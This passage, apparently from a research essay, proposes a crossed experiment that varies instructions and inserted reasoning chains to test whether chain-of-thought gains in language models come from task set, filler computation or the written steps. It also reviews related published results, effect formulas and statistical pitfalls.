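Wang's tests do not distinguish task set from step-by-step computation. On GSM8K-Platinum, removing the chosen hidden state lowered accuracy by 8.6 points more than a sham change did. Copying it from a successful run into a failed one raised accuracy by 6.3 points more than a sham did. Keeping the hidden state and corrupting the text left accuracy 4.9 points higher than doing the reverse. A model that lost its task set would probably do worse too, and might recover if the experimenter restored it.

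As a further control, the experimenter could copy the state from a successful run on a different question, as Hendel and colleagues did with their dummy queries. Information about the task, such as "this is a two-step sum", should still help, but an intermediate result from the other question, such as "3 apples are left", should not.

Another problem is that Wang counts the success of filler tokens as evidence for the null hypothesis, extra sequential computation. Filler tokens add room for parallel computation but almost no serial depth, so their success supports extra parallel computation, an explanation Wang doesn't list.

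### The closest published experiment

*Correlation or Causation* reports experiments that changed the instruction while keeping the chain, and changed the chain while keeping the instruction. These are GPT-4's accuracies:

| Task | Unchanged | Random content in the chain | Biased instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying three-digit numbers | 81.6% | 4.0% | 84.8% |
| Adding nine-digit numbers | 99.8% | 99.4% | 82.6% |
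| GSM8K | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |

Random content ruined GPT-4's multiplication but barely affected its addition, so it could apparently add without a sound chain. The biased instruction said "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, which gives a hint about one item rather than changing the task set. The researchers also never changed the instruction and the chain together, so they could not see whether the effect of one depends on the other.

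With DeepSeek-R1, the researchers left the thinking block intact and put random content only in the written solution that followed. Accuracy on addition still fell from 99.6% to 27.8%, even though the thinking block had presumably already reached the right sum. A drop in accuracy in such experiments may therefore mean that bad text ruined the answer, not that the model needed the text to find it.

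### A crossed design

The test described here is a proposal. It combines parts of published experiments, and nobody appears to have run it as a whole.

The experimenter gives the model one of two instructions, "answer directly" or "reason step by step", and then a question. The instruction comes first so that the model's stored states for it cannot depend on the question. The experimenter then inserts one of five texts, writes "The answer is", and lets the model add only a number.

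| Inserted text | Example for the apple problem |
|---|---|
| None | |
| Filler | Dots, as many tokens as the model's own chain |
| Chain from another question of the same type | "The library had 31 books and lent 12, so 31 − 12 = 19 were left." |
| The model's own chain | "The cafeteria had 23 apples and used 20, so 23 − 20 = 3 were left." |
| Own chain with one altered step | "The cafeteria had 23 apples and used 20, so 23 − 20 = 4 were left." |

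The model writes its own chain once, under the reasoning instruction. The experimenter saves that chain and inserts it word for word under both instructions. This makes ten conditions for every question, and the instruction no longer determines which steps the model can read.

Most of the texts have precedents, several of them in Boman's proposal. Puduppully and colleagues took some of their swapped chains from problems with the same number of operations, which is a good way to match them. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes moving chains between prompts in different languages. Chains from languages with a lot of training data could improve answers to prompts in languages with little training data, and moving chains the other way lowered accuracy. The test here would instead move chains between prompts that differ in task set.

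The model has to answer immediately because it might otherwise correct the altered text. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) changed the chains of nine open reasoning models in seven ways, including adding a wrong step and starting a chain on an unrelated topic. The models were then allowed to continue, and they usually still reached the right answer, sometimes after writing more than three times as much as before. In this test, such a recovery would hide the effect of the altered step.

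The inserted chains also stop before the final result. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, showed why this matters by giving models GSM8K questions with complete solutions, some of which contained wrong working or a wrong final line. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy was as follows:

| | Right final line | Wrong final line |
|---|---|---|
| Right working | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong working | 95% | 2% |

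The model mostly copied the final line. When Garcia removed that line, errors in the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by only 4 points, compared with 76 before. Larger models copied less. When the working was correct but the final line was wrong, Qwen 2.5-32B still answered 94% of questions correctly.

In the apple problem, the altered chain gives 4 as the number of apples left. If the model uses this step, it should answer 10, a number that does not appear in the prompt. The experimenter should therefore count how often the model's answer follows from the altered step, as well as how often its answer is wrong. On longer problems, the altered step has to be the last one in the text, because the model could otherwise continue from a correct later step.

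The test does not separate task set from steps perfectly, because an inserted chain also indicates the task. A model told to answer directly may switch to a reasoning task set when it reads a worked solution. The best control for this is the chain from another question, which looks just as much like a worked solution but contains no results for the question asked.

### Calculating the effects

Let Y(s, m) be the model's accuracy with instruction s and inserted text m. For the instruction, 0 means "answer directly" and 1 means "reason step by step". For the text, m₀ is no text and m₁ is the model's own chain. Then

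total effect = Y(1, m₁) − Y(0, m₀)

direct effect = Y(1, m₀) − Y(0, m₀)

indirect effect = Y(1, m₁) − Y(1, m₀)

The direct effect changes only the instruction. The indirect effect then adds the text that the instruction would normally lead the model to write. Here are some invented accuracies:

| | No text | Own chain |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40% | 80% |
| Reason step by step | 44% | 85% |

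The total effect is 85 − 40 = 45 points, the sum of a direct effect of 44 − 40 = 4 points and an indirect effect of 85 − 44 = 41 points.

These three formulas don't use the 80%, but we need it to calculate the interaction. The instruction adds 85 − 80 = 5 points when the chain is present and 4 when it is absent, so the interaction is 1 point. The chain helps almost equally under both instructions, so the model evidently doesn't need the reasoning instruction to use the chain.

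If the figure were 50% instead of 80%, the total, direct and indirect effects would still be 45, 4 and 41 points. But the chain would add only 10 points under the direct instruction, and the interaction would be 31 points. Most of the benefit would then require both the task set and the steps, so crediting all 41 points to the steps alone would be misleading.

Published formulas differ slightly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* defines the indirect effect by keeping the original prompt and changing only the chain. In the example with 80%, the indirect effect is then 80 − 40 = 40 points, and the two effects add up to 44, one point less than the total because of the interaction. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) also treats the chain as an intermediate variable, but its experiments change the problem instead of the instruction. A direct effect there can include unwritten computation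 on the item, whereas here the item stays the same.

The indirect effect still has several parts, which the other texts can separate. Suppose that under the reasoning instruction accuracy is 44% with no text, 50% with dots, 52% with another question's chain and 85% with the model's own chain. Extra tokens alone would then add 6 of the 41 points. Text that looks like a solution would add 2 more, although this is a net figure, because the other question's numbers could also mislead the model. The remaining 33 points would depend on text about this question.

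Some of those 33 points may not come from calculated results. The chain also repeats that there were 23 apples and that the cafeteria used 20, and rereading a question can help by itself. A sixth text could test for this by restating these facts without giving the result, 3.

### Borrowing from task-switching experiments

An experimenter can give people more time to prepare by showing the cue earlier. The equivalent for a model is to put filler between the instruction and the question. The model can't use this filler to work on the question because it hasn't seen the question yet.

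Prompts with filler before the question should have the same total length as prompts with filler after it. *Testing three models of cognitive stress effects* (2026) describes a human version of this control. The cue appeared either 250 or 750 milliseconds before a digit, and a cross appeared before the cue for the remaining 750 or 250 milliseconds, so every trial lasted equally long. Similarly, one prompt could have 75 dots before the question and 225 after it, and another could have the reverse, so that the answer comes at the same position in both.

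A gain from dots before the question would be good evidence for preparation. The absence of a gain would be weak evidence against it, because a model may need no extra tokens to prepare. A gain from dots after the question is also ambiguous, because Qwen3-235B benefited from such filler even when the filler could not attend to the question. The experimenter should therefore repeat this condition with attention from the dots to the question blocked.

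| Human experiment | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| More time between cue and item | More filler between instruction and question |
| More time between item and response | More filler between question and answer |
| Fixed total time, with the cue moved | Fixed total filler, with the question moved |
| Cue-only trial | Instruction with no item, followed by another task |
| Two cues for each task | Two wordings for each instruction |

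A cue-only trial needs two tasks that give different answers to the same item. Suppose the prompt contains "Task: subtract. Numbers: none" and then "Task: add. Numbers: 7 and 4". The right answer is 11. If the first instruction leaves a task set that interferes, the model should assign a higher probability to 3 than it does when the first instruction is also to add.

That comparison prompt should say "find the sum" in its first line, so that it repeats the task without repeating the word "add". The experimenter can also compare the effect of performing a task with the effect of announcing one. In one prompt, the model adds two numbers, reads an announcement of subtraction with no numbers, and then adds again. In the other, it subtracts, reads an announcement of addition, and then adds. If announcing a task matters more than performing it, the first prompt should produce more interference.

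*When Context Sticks* (2026) reports this general kind of effect in a model that predicted the values of mathematical functions. When the prompt contained more examples of one type of function, the model did worse on a second type, and more examples of the second type helped it recover. But every example included an item and its answer, so these results cannot separate preparing a task from seeing it performed. Announcing the task without giving any numbers would separate the two.

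The crossed design is still needed to measure how much a task set helps with its own task.

### Adding more dependent steps

Many models can solve the apple problem without written steps, so the experimenter should repeat the whole design on problems of increasing length. The rearranged cups problem would work for this, with perhaps 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instructions. The model's chain would give the row of cups after each instruction except the last.

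The final question should ask for only one cup, such as the one in the middle, because a model that had to name all five could do some of the work while writing the answer. A random guess at one cup would be right 20% of the time, so accuracy near 20% would mean the model has failed.

Longer lists also take longer to read, and this alone could lower accuracy. A second task can control for this by using the same lists with a different question, such as whether the number of swaps is odd. A model can check every instruction at once to answer that, so it has much less need to work through them in order.

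The number of operations in a problem is a poor measure of how many dependent steps it has. Puduppully and colleagues generated problems in which some quantities depend on others, and measured difficulty by counting the necessary operations. But two problems with seven operations can have very different numbers of dependent steps. Seven additions can combine eight numbers in three rounds, because the additions within each round don't depend on each other. Seven cup rearrangements each start from the result of the one before, although a model may combine some of them to take fewer steps.

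Their results do show what a useful range of difficulty looks like. At fifteen operations, the model trained on correct working scored 98.8%, the one trained on other problems' working scored about 20%, and the one trained without working scored 24.7%. So the irrelevant working gave no benefit at that length, and may have done some harm. On all problems of up to fifteen operations, the models scored 100.0% with correct working, 81.7% with other problems' working and 87.6% with none. An experimenter who saw only these combined scores would have greatly underestimated the value of correct steps.

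### What each explanation predicts

| | Direct effect of the task set | Unwritten item-specific computation | Step-by-step computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instruction, keep the text | Accuracy changes | Little change | Little change |
| Add dots after the question | No further gain | Gain, if the work can run in parallel | No gain |
| Insert another question's chain | Gain only if it changes the task set | About the same gain as dots | No gain, or some harm |
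| Insert the model's own chain | No more gain than from another question's chain | About the same gain as dots | Large gain under either instruction |
| Alter the last step | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same | Answer follows the altered step |
| Add more dependent steps | Gain eventually fades | Gain from dots eventually fades | Advantage of the own chain over dots grows |

An indirect effect of the task set would produce the pattern in the last column. It should show up outside the crossed design too, with the reasoning instruction making the model write useful steps more often when it is free to write. If the instruction also makes the model better at using steps, the interaction between instruction and steps will be large.

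A mixed result is likely. For example, dots might recover much of the gain on problems with two cup rearrangements and none of it on problems with 32. That would mean unwritten computation is enough for short problems but written steps are necessary for long ones, so the test should include problems of several lengths.

Altering a step is the most direct test of whether a model uses its steps, but a model can use steps it doesn't need. Its accuracy on the same question without written steps shows whether it needed them.

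### What could go wrong

The inserted text may look unnatural, especially when a long chain follows an instruction to answer directly. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open reasoning models notice changes to their reasoning in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance. Warning them improved detection only slightly, even when another model's chain had replaced their own.

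Irrelevant steps were easier to spot. When the models were told that a chain on an exam question contained an inserted step, they found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, compared with less than 10% for a paraphrased or deleted step. Changing a digit in a relevant step is therefore probably safer than inserting a sentence about something else, although a model could react to strange text without being able to report it.

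Even a harmless-looking sentence can change a model's answers. In one version of Garcia's experiment, the sentence "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." replaced the final answer, and Qwen 2.5-7B then put a minus sign in front of its answer in 94 of 100 cases. Experimenters need to read the answers as well as score them, and to try more than one wording of each text.

The model's own chains can also contain errors. Puduppully and colleagues used a program to check their model's chains and found that, on the longest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers from the model trained on correct working came with invalid working. All of the model's chains should count towards Y(1, m₁), because it measures how the model performs. But the altered-step test should use only chains that were valid before the alteration, because otherwise the experimenter can't tell which answer should follow.

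Ceiling effects can hide a direct effect or distort the interaction. If a model already gets 98% right without text, an instruction can add at most 2 points. The invented figures have the same problem. Going from 40% to 44% multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.18, while going from 80% to 85% multiplies them by 1.42. The 1-point interaction therefore looks negligible in percentages but fairly large in odds. The experimenter should choose problems of medium difficulty and report both percentages and odds.

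A model may also be accurate without written steps because it has memorised the problems. Generated problems mostly avoid this, since the experimenter can make new ones for each test. Ye and colleagues, who created the generator that Puduppully and colleagues used, estimate that it can produce more than 90 trillion solution patterns, before varying the numbers and wording. A model can't have memorised the answers to these new problems, but it may still have learned a general shortcut in training.

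Demonstrations can make the instruction nearly irrelevant, as they may have done in Greenblatt's control. But without demonstrations, some models don't use the required format, and better formatting could be mistaken for better reasoning. A compromise is to use demonstrations from an unrelated task with the same answer format, such as counting the letters in a word. The experimenter could also vary demonstrations of the real task as a separate factor, since they are likely to create a stronger task set than a one-sentence instruction does.

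Finally, detecting a difference of a few points requires many questions. Suppose that changing the instruction turns 7% of the answers from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong, a net gain of 4 points. An experimenter who gives the same questions under both instructions would need about 480 questions for an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the 5% significance level. Detecting an interaction of 1 point, with a similar number of changed answers, would take about 15,000 questions.

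Small samples have already led to doubtful conclusions. In *Correlation or Causation*, random content in the chain lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the logic benchmark FOLIO from 68.6% to 63.7%. With only 204 questions, this 4.9-point drop was not statistically significant, and the paper concluded that the chain did not cause the answer. A margin of error would have been more informative, because it would have shown that the data were also compatible with a substantial effect.

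The test also requires researchers to control how the model's reply starts. Napa and colleagues could not include the leading commercial models because their developers don't let outsiders insert a chain of thought. Outside researchers would have to run the test on open models, while the developers could run it on their own models.
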